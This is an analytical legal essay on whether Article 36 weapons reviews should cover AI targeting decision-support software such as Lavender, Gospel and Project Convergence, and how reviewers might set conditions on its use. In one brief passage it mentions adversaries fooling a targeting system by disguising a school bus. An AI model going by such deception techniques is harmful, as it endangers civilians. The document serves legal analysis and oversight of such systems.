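# Legal Review of Military AI Decision Support as a Human–Machine System

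## Legal review of weapons and software that advises on targets

In the law of armed conflict, a legal review is a state's check, before it uses a new weapon, means or method of warfare, on whether that use would break international law. The practice developed for physical arms such as mines, bullets and missiles. Armed forces now also acquire targeting software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to filter intelligence, predict what an enemy will do, or recommend people and buildings to attack. These decision-support tools advise a person who decides what to do, and they do not fire weapons themselves. Whether civilians come to harm therefore depends on both the software and that person. Lawyers disagree about whether a review should examine weapons alone, the software with limits on its use, or the software and its users as one human–machine system.

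### What Article 36 requires

The legal basis for weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that party. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has published a handbook on these reviews, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006).

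The words "some or all" matter because only a few weapons, such as poison, are unlawful in every use. Incendiary weapons are more typical. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that no general ban covers them, but reads the rule against unnecessary suffering as forbidding their use against people, though not against an empty vehicle. A review can therefore end in refusal, approval, or approval with limits.

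Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Lawyers generally take a weapon to be an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. A method of warfare is the way a force generally uses weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing, as opposed to the tactics of one operation. States and scholars have not agreed on whether software that only advises fits any of these categories.

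The duty to review starts with "study", which Buchan reads to include research that a state pays a company or university to do. The duty also covers surveillance software for the police once the state sees a military application for it. A light review is enough at the study stage, but development calls for a closer one. A state that buys a finished product must make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval, partly because it may plan to use the product in ways the seller never considered. The Lieber Institute's *Armenia's Military Procurement from India and Article 36* argues that Armenia cannot rely on an Indian review, because it would measure a weapon against India's doctrine and treaty commitments, which differ from Armenia's. Adoption, the step before entry into service, may need only a short further check if the earlier reviews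 were sound.

### Who has to do it, and who does

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, which numbered 174 according to *Customary International Humanitarian Law and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (2022). The United States, Israel and India are not parties, but they would still have to conduct reviews if the duty were also part of customary international law, which binds states generally because they follow its rules in practice and accept them as law.

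The ICRC thinks the duty to review new weapons "arguably" extends to every state, because no state may use unlawful weapons, and a state that takes its obligations seriously has to find out whether a new weapon is unlawful. It also points out that Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. A separate argument is based on treaties. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, particularly where successive treaties contain the same rule, and the idea of assessing future weapons already appears in an 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles.

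Buchan finds two difficulties with the argument from treaties. First, many parties to the Protocol probably do not carry out reviews, which weakens the evidence of a general practice. Second, the conduct of states outside the treaty should carry special weight, but only two, the United States and Israel, are known to review weapons. The United States does so as policy and has expressly stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them an obligation.

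A middle position seems the most defensible. All states have a customary duty to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them, and Buchan argues that this duty already requires a review before a new weapon reaches the battlefield. The duty is narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply during a weapon's study and development, and it covers only the laws of war, whereas Article 36 extends to human rights law, environmental law and any other law that binds the state. The ICRC's argument from logic supports a duty of roughly this scope, because a state needs some way of knowing that its weapons are lawful, but that premise does not determine when the review must happen or how much law it must cover.

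The usual figure is that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews of weapons. Buchan repeats it in 2026, but it comes from a July 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. Earlier surveys found fewer still. By 2006 the ICRC had received the founding documents of review procedures from six states (Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States), while France and the United Kingdom reported that they had procedures but did not hand them over. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described the procedures of nine states. These counts depend on what governments disclose, and states tend to keep the reviews themselves secret. Countries missing from the lists may therefore still conduct reviews, and being listed doesn't show that a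 country conducts them well.

### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a review can be done by a standing committee or by a single official with the right legal knowledge and access to technical experts. The order of questions in the ICRC guide is still fairly settled, and Buchan follows much the same order.

The reviewer first asks whether the duty applies, that is, whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The ICRC reads that phrase broadly, to include off-the-shelf purchases and how troops are to use a weapon under doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures.

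If the duty applies, the reviewer checks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts this kind of weapon. Such rules cover poison, biological and chemical weapons, lasers designed to blind, and (for parties to the 1997 convention) anti-personnel mines. Nothing on the ICRC's list concerns software, so the reviewer of a targeting tool would move quickly to the next question.

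The reviewer considers whether a general rule prohibits the weapon. General rules forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The reviewer also considers the rules on the conduct of attacks. If no rule covers the case, the ICRC says the reviewer should consider "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", known as the Martens clause. Buchan sees the clause as an aid to interpreting the other rules, not as a separate test.

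Finally, a reviewer can approve a weapon subject to conditions on its use. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be hard to use lawfully against a target in the middle of a town. A reviewer who approves it should attach conditions, and the armed forces should write them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives a more modern example of an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the circumstances in which they may deploy it.

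The reviewer assesses only the "normal or expected use". The phrase comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which has not yet been replaced. The commentary does not require states to foresee every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. This limit is sensible and easy to apply to a rifle, but it is harder to apply to advice. An analyst who approves a recommendation without looking at the evidence behind it might be misusing the software, but if the unit's workload leaves no time to look, the same behaviour probably counts as expected use. The ICRC insists that a weapon's effects result from its design combined with how it is used, and that reviewers must examine both.

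### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules on attacks recur in almost every discussion of targeting software.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Buchan illustrates it with a soldier who hears rustling in dense woodland and fires blindly into the trees, which is probably an unlawful, indiscriminate attack. Firing into the same woodland would probably be lawful if the soldier were crossing enemy territory and intelligence had reported an attack planned from there.

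Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a full block of flats to kill one junior fighter would plainly violate this rule. Buchan sees a clear risk of excessive harm in the Israeli tool Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes, because those targets can be low-ranking and live in built-up areas.

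Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the expected harm is not excessive. A commander might wait until a street has emptied, or choose a smaller bomb.

Compliance with all three depends on circumstances, and commanders normally judge it at the time. A reviewer working years earlier can ask only whether forces will be able to use the capability lawfully in foreseeable situations. The woodland example also shows why decision-support tools, which provide information, are awkward to review this way. The rifle and the trees are the same in both versions, and only the soldier's information makes one attack a probable violation and the other probably lawful.

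### Where the software enters the targeting cycle

Military doctrines describe targeting as a cycle, and each divides it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals of the targeting effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and select the most suitable means of attack.
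3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the person or object and attack.
4. Staff assess how effective the attack was.

In practice the phases overlap, and the process can return to earlier ones. Force is used during the mission, but the decision to use it may begin much earlier, when someone adds a name to a list.

Decision-support tools can do one or more of three things within this cycle. They can describe a situation by filtering information and flagging what seems relevant, predict developments such as enemy troop movements, and make recommendations by proposing a course of action or nominating a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Current tools learn patterns from large volumes of data.

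Blanchard and Bruun find little sign that AI yet meaningfully helps to set goals. Most current and near-future uses are in the other phases of targeting. When staff compile target lists, software can nominate people whose daily habits resemble those of existing suspects. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target, and some commentators hope that AI can improve estimates of civilian harm. During a mission, software can track a target's location. Where's Daddy? reportedly does this with mobile phone location data. After the mission, software can help assess the damage.

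Decision support systems differ considerably in how close their output is to a decision to kill. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. The first group includes a system from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. The second includes Lavender, an Israeli system. According to press accounts based largely on interviews with intelligence personnel, Lavender gives individuals a risk score drawn from their calls, messaging data, social media connections and changes of residence, and ranks them as possible targets. Both kinds of tool can make the same mistake equally often, but a mistaken nomination is more dangerous because of what people use it for.

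### Advice and autonomous weapons compared

Much of the diplomatic debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common characterisation of these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on. States were still arguing in 2025 over whether to include "identify". Autonomous weapons need not use AI, and some writers even count landmines among them.

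An autonomous weapon operates only in the mission phase. People decide in advance, and in general terms, what sort of target it may attack, and the machine applies that decision to a particular object. With decision support, a person decides whether to attack the particular target. Some systems can work either way, depending on their settings. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system as an example. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without waiting for an operator. They also warn that a decision-support tool can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operators approve whatever it recommends.

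An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support tool that makes the same error harms no one until a person believes its output and acts on it. People tend to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, a tendency called automation bias.

Suppose two units use identical software, and 10 of every 100 people it nominates as targets are civilians. Analysts in one unit compare each nomination with other intelligence and catch nine of the ten errors. Analysts in the other have less time and catch one. The first unit therefore exposes one civilian to attack and the second exposes nine, but a laboratory test of the software would give the same 10 per cent error rate for both. The test accurately measures the software's nominations but does not measure the analysts' approvals, which account for the entire difference.

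## The case for reviewing only weapons

Under the narrowest view, legal review covers weapons but not advisory software. A weapon injures people or damages property, and a weapon system adds only the parts the weapon needs to do so. Software that informs a person is neither. If one unit's analysts approve mistaken nominations that another unit's analysts would catch, supporters of this view see a problem with the first unit's decisions, which the law of armed conflict already governs when the attack takes place.

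### Definitions of a weapon

The US armed services define weapons in ways that fit this view well. Under the Army's 1979 regulation, which the SIPRI (2017) compendium quotes, weapons are devices meant to injure, destroy or disable enemy people or property. A weapon system also includes the components it needs to operate, but only those with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". The Navy's definition excludes the ships and aircraft that launch weapons. The Air Force's also excludes launch platforms, including intercontinental ballistic missiles.

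A bomber contributes much more directly to an explosion than a list of suggested targets does, so if the bomber is not a weapon, the list can hardly be one. The comparison is fair as a point about definitions, but lawyers do review the bombs the aircraft carries, and the list has no equivalent part for them to review.

In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, Biller and Schmitt (2019) compared the features of universally accepted weapons and concluded that cyber capabilities cannot logically be either weapons or means of warfare. If code for attacking networks does not qualify, software that ranks suspects for an analyst is even less likely to. But they accept that some cyber operations are methods of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. Their argument is therefore more useful to a state outside the treaty than to a party, especially since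 a 2013 manual on air and missile warfare found a customary duty to review weapons but too little state practice to support one for methods.

### The law at the moment of attack

Whoever authorises an attack must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, using the information available at the time, even if the tools they use are excluded from review. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes the standard as that of a reasonable commander. In the Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A tool's recommendation is part of that information, much like a report from a human analyst.

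Trabucco and Larsen apply the standard to Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. They conclude that a commander could not escape responsibility for civilian deaths by blaming the recommendation, because officers at several levels authorise each target. A commander who reasonably doubts a tool's reliability must stop using it, even if higher command has ordered its use.

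The best argument for reviewing only weapons is that it makes an identifiable person responsible. That person knows what is happening around the target that day, which a reviewer who approved the software three years earlier would not know.

### What the United States reviews

The United States comes close to this view in practice. In answers to a SIPRI questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said its policy requires an authorised lawyer to review the intended acquisition of "weapons or weapon systems". The policy does not specifically require a review of new methods of warfare, although a lawyer reviewing a weapon will often consider any new method suggested for it. The department has no central review body, so the Army, Navy and Air Force each assign reviews to their own Judge Advocate General, the service's senior military lawyer.

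These reviews can still cover software if it is itself a weapon. The current U.S. Army regulation, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), covers cyber weapons as well as conventional ones and applies to off-the-shelf purchases. Air Force policy from 2011 required legal review of all "weapons and cyber capabilities" before their use in operations.

Targeting software that only advises is treated differently. Michael Meier, the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, gave three examples in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, published in December 2022. The Army had linked three systems in a 2020 demonstration called Project Convergence:

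- TITAN, a ground station, combined data from satellites and other sources to produce targeting information.
- Prometheus used that information to identify targets and generate their coordinates.
- FIRESTORM matched the targets to available weapons and sent the options to a commander, who chose.

Together the three systems cut the time from receiving sensor data to selecting a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 2020 FIRESTORM found six ways to strike a particular target, and a year later, with a better algorithm and more sensors and weapons on the network, it found 21. Meier concluded that none of the three needed a weapons review, because none selects or engages a target on its own.

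Meier was describing the rule more than defending it. He mainly argued that the Pentagon could not rely on weapons reviews to enforce its ethical principles for AI, partly because so many AI systems never receive one. He left open whether the United States should extend reviews to software that informs targeting decisions, and said this might be unfeasible or too burdensome.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) also finds that no public US military rules would govern a tool like Gospel unless it were built into an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, regards this gap as a failure of regulation and wants a standard of human control that also covers target development.

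### Where a weapon system ends

Most weapons depend on other equipment, so a rule that covers only weapons needs some way to decide which equipment belongs to them. The Netherlands and Switzerland addressed this in a 2017 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Buchan borrows its test of whether a system is an "integral element" of the weapon. The two governments gave the example of a targeting sensor. If a state acquires the sensor and installs it as part of a missile system, or as a critical component of one, the missile's reviewer must consider the sensor too. By implication, the same sensor on a border watchtower would not need a weapons review.

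Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system that identifies incoming projectiles, predicts where they will land and decides whether to intercept them. He treats all of it as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a target to engaging it.

The same reasoning applies to a program that finds vehicles in drone footage. Suppose it sends their coordinates straight to an artillery battery's fire-control system, which aims and fires the guns. The guns then rely on the program as a missile relies on its sensor, so the program is part of the weapon system and a reviewer has to examine its accuracy. Now suppose another unit uses the program to produce a list, and analysts check each entry against other intelligence before sending anything to the battery. Because the analysts decide what reaches the battery, the program is not part of the weapon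 in that unit, even though its code and error rate are the same.

The Army's 1979 wording is narrower than the Dutch and Swiss test. Neither a sensor nor a program that sends coordinates injures anyone directly, so a literal reader could exclude both. Directive 3000.09 closes much of that gap by requiring legal reviews of weapon systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

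The Project Convergence systems are harder to categorize. One program passes data to the next until the commander chooses an option, and only that choice separates the three programs from the weapons. The choice means little if the commander always accepts the first option, but the integral-element test depends only on whether a person intervenes, not on how much thought that person gives the decision.

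It also produces different results for different installations of the same product. The US military is adopting the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that links operators to sensor feeds, military platforms and algorithms. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 commentary, Maven can be part of any warfare process and is not tied to particular hardware. The commentary quotes a Palantir executive who called the system "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran, although a supplier has an obvious interest in saying so.

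By Meier's reasoning, an installation of Maven that shows possible targets to analysts would not need a weapons review, but one that passes targets directly to a launcher probably would, because it would be part of the launcher's weapon system. A unit could move from the first arrangement to the second by changing a connection, long after the purchase. US policy allows for a new review when a weapon changes substantially, but someone has to recognise that the connection has created a weapon system. Outsiders have little chance of checking because the records of US reviews are classified, so the lack of a public document would not show whether lawyers had reviewed Maven or any part of it.

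### Misuse, foresight and workload

Supporters of the narrow view also argue that, because a review covers only normal or expected use, careless approvals should be left to training and discipline. This is convincing where analysts ignore their unit's procedures, but not where the planned use requires them to rush.

A second argument is that reviewers cannot foresee individual attacks. A building that soldiers occupy on Monday may shelter families by Friday. According to SIPRI, the United States holds that targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because whether an attack is directed at a military objective may be clear only once the facts of the operation are known. But reviewers cannot foresee individual attacks with bombs either, and they still ask whether a bomb can be aimed accurately enough. They could likewise ask how often a program misclassifies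 homes as barracks without predicting what will be in any particular building.

The practical objection to reviewing more than weapons is the workload. Sweden's review delegation, an independent body of legal, technical, medical and military experts, was completing only two or three reviews a year in 2017. If every update to a targeting tool needed a review, a single tool updated monthly would require twelve a year, at least four times as many. Reviewing weapons alone already creates pressure to spread the work. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* suggests that the US Army could delegate some categories of review to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of operations, perhaps with headquarters reviewing the base system and local staff reviewing modifications. It also recommends that the Army define more strictly which changes count as substantial.

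Reviewing every piece of military software would overwhelm offices of this size, but they could review target nominators without also reviewing payroll programs. According to SIPRI, Norway's rules already call for a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, though the compendium does not give the number or depth of these assessments. Trabucco and Larsen set out criteria that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has proposed for choosing which tools to review. The criteria include whether a tool provides intelligence that commanders can act on, rather than only presenting information, and whether its intended use contributes to harm on the battlefield. The workload argument justifies a filter of this kind, but not the exclusion of a tool like Gospel, which would be near the top of any sensible list of tools to review.

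### Errors that repeat across attacks

The most serious objection to the narrow view is that a tool can influence thousands of decisions in the same way before anyone assesses a single attack. In an abstract published with the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021), Klonowska argues that tools that never fire can still play a critical role in a long chain of human and machine decisions. In a 2022 post on an ICRC blog, she argues that because reviews include cyber capabilities, they could also include other systems that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects. She would still exclude espionage that only collects information.

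Speed makes the problem worse. Trabucco and Larsen report that Gospel can generate 200 targets in 10 days, while a team of 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days. At those rates, if both were wrong about one target in 20, Gospel would add an average of one mistaken target to the list every day, and the analysts one every 20 days.

The software's mistakes are also more likely to have a common cause. Suppose it has learned to treat a certain type of rooftop antenna as the sign of a command post. It may then misidentify homes with that antenna all over a city. Each commander sees one recommendation, finds nothing obviously wrong with it and authorises a strike. Each might meet the reasonable commander standard, because none had reason to suspect the pattern. The duty to stop using an unreliable tool would not help until somebody compared the results of many strikes, and by then people would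 have died.

Armed forces test a missile to learn its error rate before a commander uses it, and the legal reviewer considers the results. It is hard to see why a commander should be expected to discover a targeting program's error rate in combat.

A defender of the narrow view can accept all this and still argue that the checks belong outside weapons review. Trabucco and Larsen argue that testing and validation before a military buys a system can address many of Klonowska's concerns. Those tests could well reveal the antenna problem. But the US Department of Defense regards testing as prudent military practice, not generally as a requirement of international law, and some states are speeding up procurement to keep pace with AI. An engineer can establish that a program misidentifies 5 per cent of homes, but it is a legal question whether a force can rely on such a program, and with what safeguards.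 Trabucco and Larsen acknowledge that a tool without a formal weapons review may receive less scrutiny on this point, and suggest that procurement could include a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. Their proposal would reserve the term "weapons review" for weapons while giving up the claim that only weapons need a lawyer's approval before use.

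## The case for reviewing the software and setting conditions on its use

States that have joined Additional Protocol I may have to conduct a legal review of targeting software before it enters service. Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and some lawyers argue that targeting software is a means of warfare, or that using it is a method. A reviewer can approve the software with conditions on where units may use it, against which targets and after what checks.

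### Software as a means of warfare

Lawyers once commonly read "means and methods" as a weapon's design and the way troops would use it. Under that reading, software that only advises falls outside Article 36 unless it is part of a weapon.

The broader reading, which also covers equipment that is not a weapon, draws heavily on a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. His test is whether the equipment has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force it belongs to. Klonowska gives the example of mine clearance vehicles, which injure nobody but may have to clear a path before troops can attack across a minefield.

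Buchan applies this definition to software using a test from SIPRI's 2017 compendium, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Software that nominates targets clearly meets this test. Buchan excludes software for mapping terrain and for navigating aircraft and ships. He does not exempt software because a person makes the final decision on each target.

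McClelland's exclusions are harder to justify than his inclusions. A bomber crew must navigate to reach its target, so navigation software seems to affect offensive capability at least as directly as a mine clearance vehicle does. His definition alone does not separate the two, but the SIPRI test does, because its criterion is whether the information is used in targeting. That criterion also makes the need for a review depend on how a force uses a product. A program that maps streets so that supply trucks can avoid damaged roads would not need a review, but it probably would if planners used the same map to estimate how many people live around a target.

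States have not agreed on how far Article 36 covers decision support. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, "is up for debate". In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found that states and experts had still not systematically addressed the question. Opponents of review can point to the word "direct", since a list of targets has no effect until someone acts on it. Klonowska replies that the Protocol's drafters deliberately left the terms open so that states could not avoid a review by developing tools that fitted no existing definition. This is a good reason to read "means" broadly, but it leaves the limits of the term undecided.

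Klonowska tries to draw the line in her chapter *Article 36* (2022). A tool needs a review if it meets all four of her criteria:

- It poses a challenge to the application of the law of armed conflict.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

In her 2022 blog post, she illustrates a similar list with facial recognition software that began as a civilian product. A military connects the software to a drone's camera and a database of suspected terrorists. The software tends to misidentify some women. If troops rely on its matches to choose targets, it needs a review. The camera feed alone would not need one, because it displays a scene without interpreting it. The criterion about legal challenges is slightly circular, since a state conducts a review partly to find out whether a tool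 poses any. A short preliminary screening could address that problem. The list is still more precise than the word "direct".

### The reported Israeli systems

Much of the argument concerns three systems that Israel reportedly used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Buchan describes them using press reports and Human Rights Watch material.

Lavender combines data from different sources to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets. Analysts assess whether each person is a lawful target and pass their recommendations to more senior intelligence officers, who decide. Attack planners then choose the time, place and weapon. Gospel's suggestions of buildings and other structures also go to analysts and then to senior officers.

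Israel often pairs Lavender with Where's Daddy?, which tracks the suggested targets to their homes. The reported reason is that a strike on a home is more likely to succeed than one on a tunnel or bunker. Human operators still decide whether and when to attack.

The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system that reporters called Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify targets independently, and its procedures require an assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. Intelligence officers quoted in the press described much more cursory checks.

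The dispute makes little difference to whether Lavender is a means of warfare. Even a database that only cross-references intelligence collects and processes information used in targeting if analysts consult it when they choose targets. The dispute matters much more for the conditions a reviewer should set. A requirement that analysts verify every target thoroughly could be the most important condition in the approval, unless they already do so, in which case it changes nothing.

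Outsiders cannot be sure that Israel reviewed any of the three. Buchan counts Israel among the states that review weapons, but an article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted review procedures.

### The use of software as a method of warfare

In their 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland described a method of warfare as the "structural" use of a weapon or means, as distinct from the tactics, techniques and procedures of troops on the battlefield. Buchan's examples are attacks that flood a computer network with traffic and the use of AI-enabled drone swarms.

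Suppose an army adopts a standing practice in which software nominates targets, one analyst checks each nomination and a senior officer approves the results in batches. That is structural use, so Article 36 would require a review. If one night shift skips the analyst's check, the shift has departed from the existing method, but the army has not adopted a new one.

According to Buchan, Klonowska implies that decision-support tools can be means of warfare but concludes that what matters for Article 36 is that they at least amount to methods. Her paper *Article 36* describes such tools as contributing to the "co-production of hostilities", which helps to explain why. A reviewer who regards the software's use as a method has to ask who reads the output, what else they consult and what they do next, as well as checking the error rate, where a review of the software only as equipment might stop.

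This approach helps when a force finds a new use for old software. An air force might take a years-old police program for finding stolen cars and use it to follow vehicles it intends to bomb. It would then have a new method to review, even if it had no new equipment. The approach also avoids the argument over whether advice has a "direct" impact. Even Biller and Schmitt accept that some cyber operations are methods.

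Treating the software's use as a method also has drawbacks. A program at the research stage may not yet have a settled use to review. Some states, including the United States, do not specifically require reviews of new methods. The Dutch and Swiss distinction could also exclude some of the most important facts about a targeting tool. For example, a unit's local procedures may set how many minutes an analyst spends on each nomination, and a strict reader could classify those procedures as tactics. The ICRC's 2006 guide, however, includes operating procedures in the review. Software reviewers should follow the guide on this, because ignoring working procedures would lose the main advantage of treating the software's use as a method.

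### The ICRC's position on decision support

The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* treats AI integrated into weapons as a means of warfare and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method. Buchan would class Gospel as a means, while the ICRC's wording suggests that its use is a method. A party to the Protocol has to review both means and methods, so the label would not affect the outcome there, though it could in a state that reviews equipment but not methods.

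The ICRC separates what it thinks the law requires from what it recommends as policy. It says states "must" review decision-support tools that form part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which they expect to use one. It says they "should consider" reviewing every such tool involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. Under this division, a program that nominates buildings for air strikes needs a review, while one that recommends which prisoners to release falls under the broader recommendation. The boundary is not entirely clear, because elsewhere the ICRC says only that states "should" review tools that affect the use of weapons.

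The reviews that the ICRC has in mind extend beyond the code. Reviewers must consider how people tend to behave with such tools, including automation bias, and the particular difficulties of using them in armed conflict. The ICRC also recommends several limits on use that a reviewer could turn into conditions:

- Armed forces should use a tool only for tasks and in contexts for which they have rigorously tested and reviewed it.
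- Users should compare its output with all other reasonably available information, and never rely on it as the sole basis for a legal assessment.
- Commanders should consider deliberately slowing some stages of planning to leave time for thought.
- If a tool proves unreliable, its users should stop using it until developers have modified and retested it and lawyers have reviewed it again.

It would entirely bar decision-support tools from the command and control of nuclear weapons and from sending recommendations directly to weapons that attack people autonomously.

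The ICRC calls these recommendations preliminary, and its reading of Article 36 does not bind states. The reading is persuasive for tools like Gospel, because a force that follows a program's target nominations has changed how it uses its weapons, even if the program is not connected to a weapon. It is less persuasive for tools further from an attack. Software that predicts fuel shortages also influences how a force uses its aircraft, and the ICRC does not say exactly how much influence makes a review necessary.

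### Review as guidance to commanders

Buchan proposes that states treat legal review as a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer both decides whether forces can use a capability lawfully and tells commanders how to do so. He derives this from the words "some or all circumstances" in Article 36, because a reviewer who identifies the circumstances in which use would be unlawful can pass them on to commanders. Australia's guide already allows something similar, since its reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful and add "employment considerations" to the approval.

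The reviewer first has to understand the capability well enough to set sensible limits. Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. He does not consider good test results enough if nobody can explain them, because the system's compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also deceive the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. If the experts cannot satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

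Conditions on use work well for Buchan's armed vehicle, which is reliable only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. A commander can check most of the reviewer's conditions with a map and a weather forecast, and engineers could build the speed condition into the machine with a speed limiter. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan quotes, says that a review may make approval depend either on "specific instructions" or on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible".

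Buchan's proposed conditions for Where's Daddy? address the risk of excessive harm from strikes on homes. The reviewer would warn commanders of this risk and require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were at risk, or using a more precise or less destructive munition.

Suppose the system reports at 11 p.m. that a junior fighter has entered a block of flats. The report gives his location but no information about who is asleep in the other flats. Under Buchan's condition, someone has to find out as much as they feasibly can about who is there before an attack goes ahead, and the attack may well have to wait. Waiting may mean losing the target, because he is often easiest to find at home when his family and neighbours are there too.

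Critics could fairly object that commanders already have these duties under the rules on proportionality and precautions, but a reminder is still useful. Once a reviewer has recorded a specific danger, it is harder for a commander to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and the armed forces can make the assessment a compulsory step in their rules of engagement. But the condition leaves the difficult judgement to the commander. A limit that forbade using the system to plan strikes on low-ranking targets in blocks of flats would be easier to enforce, though Buchan does not go that far.

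Buchan's approach also covers legal questions unrelated to the attack itself, which a reviewer who looked only at the accuracy of the nominations would miss. Tools that rank or track people may depend on surveillance of an entire population, most of whom are civilians. Such surveillance raises questions of human rights law, and Buchan would have the reviewer tell commanders to consider limiting its scope, duration and intensity. States that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights may also have to satisfy an eight-part test that the Convention's court applies to mass surveillance.

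### Whether users can follow the conditions

Conditions work only if the people using a tool understand them and can follow them. At a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons, which Buchan cites, several participants said that users and their legal advisers needed to understand the circumstances for which a reviewer had approved a system. An approval that stays in a classified file at headquarters would not give them that understanding. Reviewing the software cannot establish whether the conditions have reached its users.

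Even users who know the conditions may be unable to meet them. For example, a reviewer might approve a target nominator on condition that an analyst confirms every nomination from an independent source. If each check takes half an hour and the software produces 200 nominations a day, the checks require 100 hours of work. A unit with five analysts on 12-hour shifts has only 60. The analysts can check 120 nominations properly and leave 80 unchecked, or hurry through all 200. The unit cannot both comply and act on every nomination, even though the condition is clear and the software performs as it did in testing.

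A reviewer could solve this problem by limiting the software to 120 nominations a day. But to choose that figure, the reviewer would need to know how many analysts the unit has and how long they take per nomination, and neither is in the software's test results. Commanders would also have to accept the limit and lose some of the speed they bought the software for.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that efforts to reduce the risk of harm must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. They give the example of Gospel, where people reportedly keep formal authority over each strike but the system is geared towards moving quickly from recommendation to attack. They warn that without well-designed procedures, such a system could in practice automate the targeting decision. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly finds that the difficulty lies less in a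 tool's design or initial assessment than in how forces use it during targeting. It raises the unresolved question of how to make legal reviews robust enough to cover the manner and context of use.

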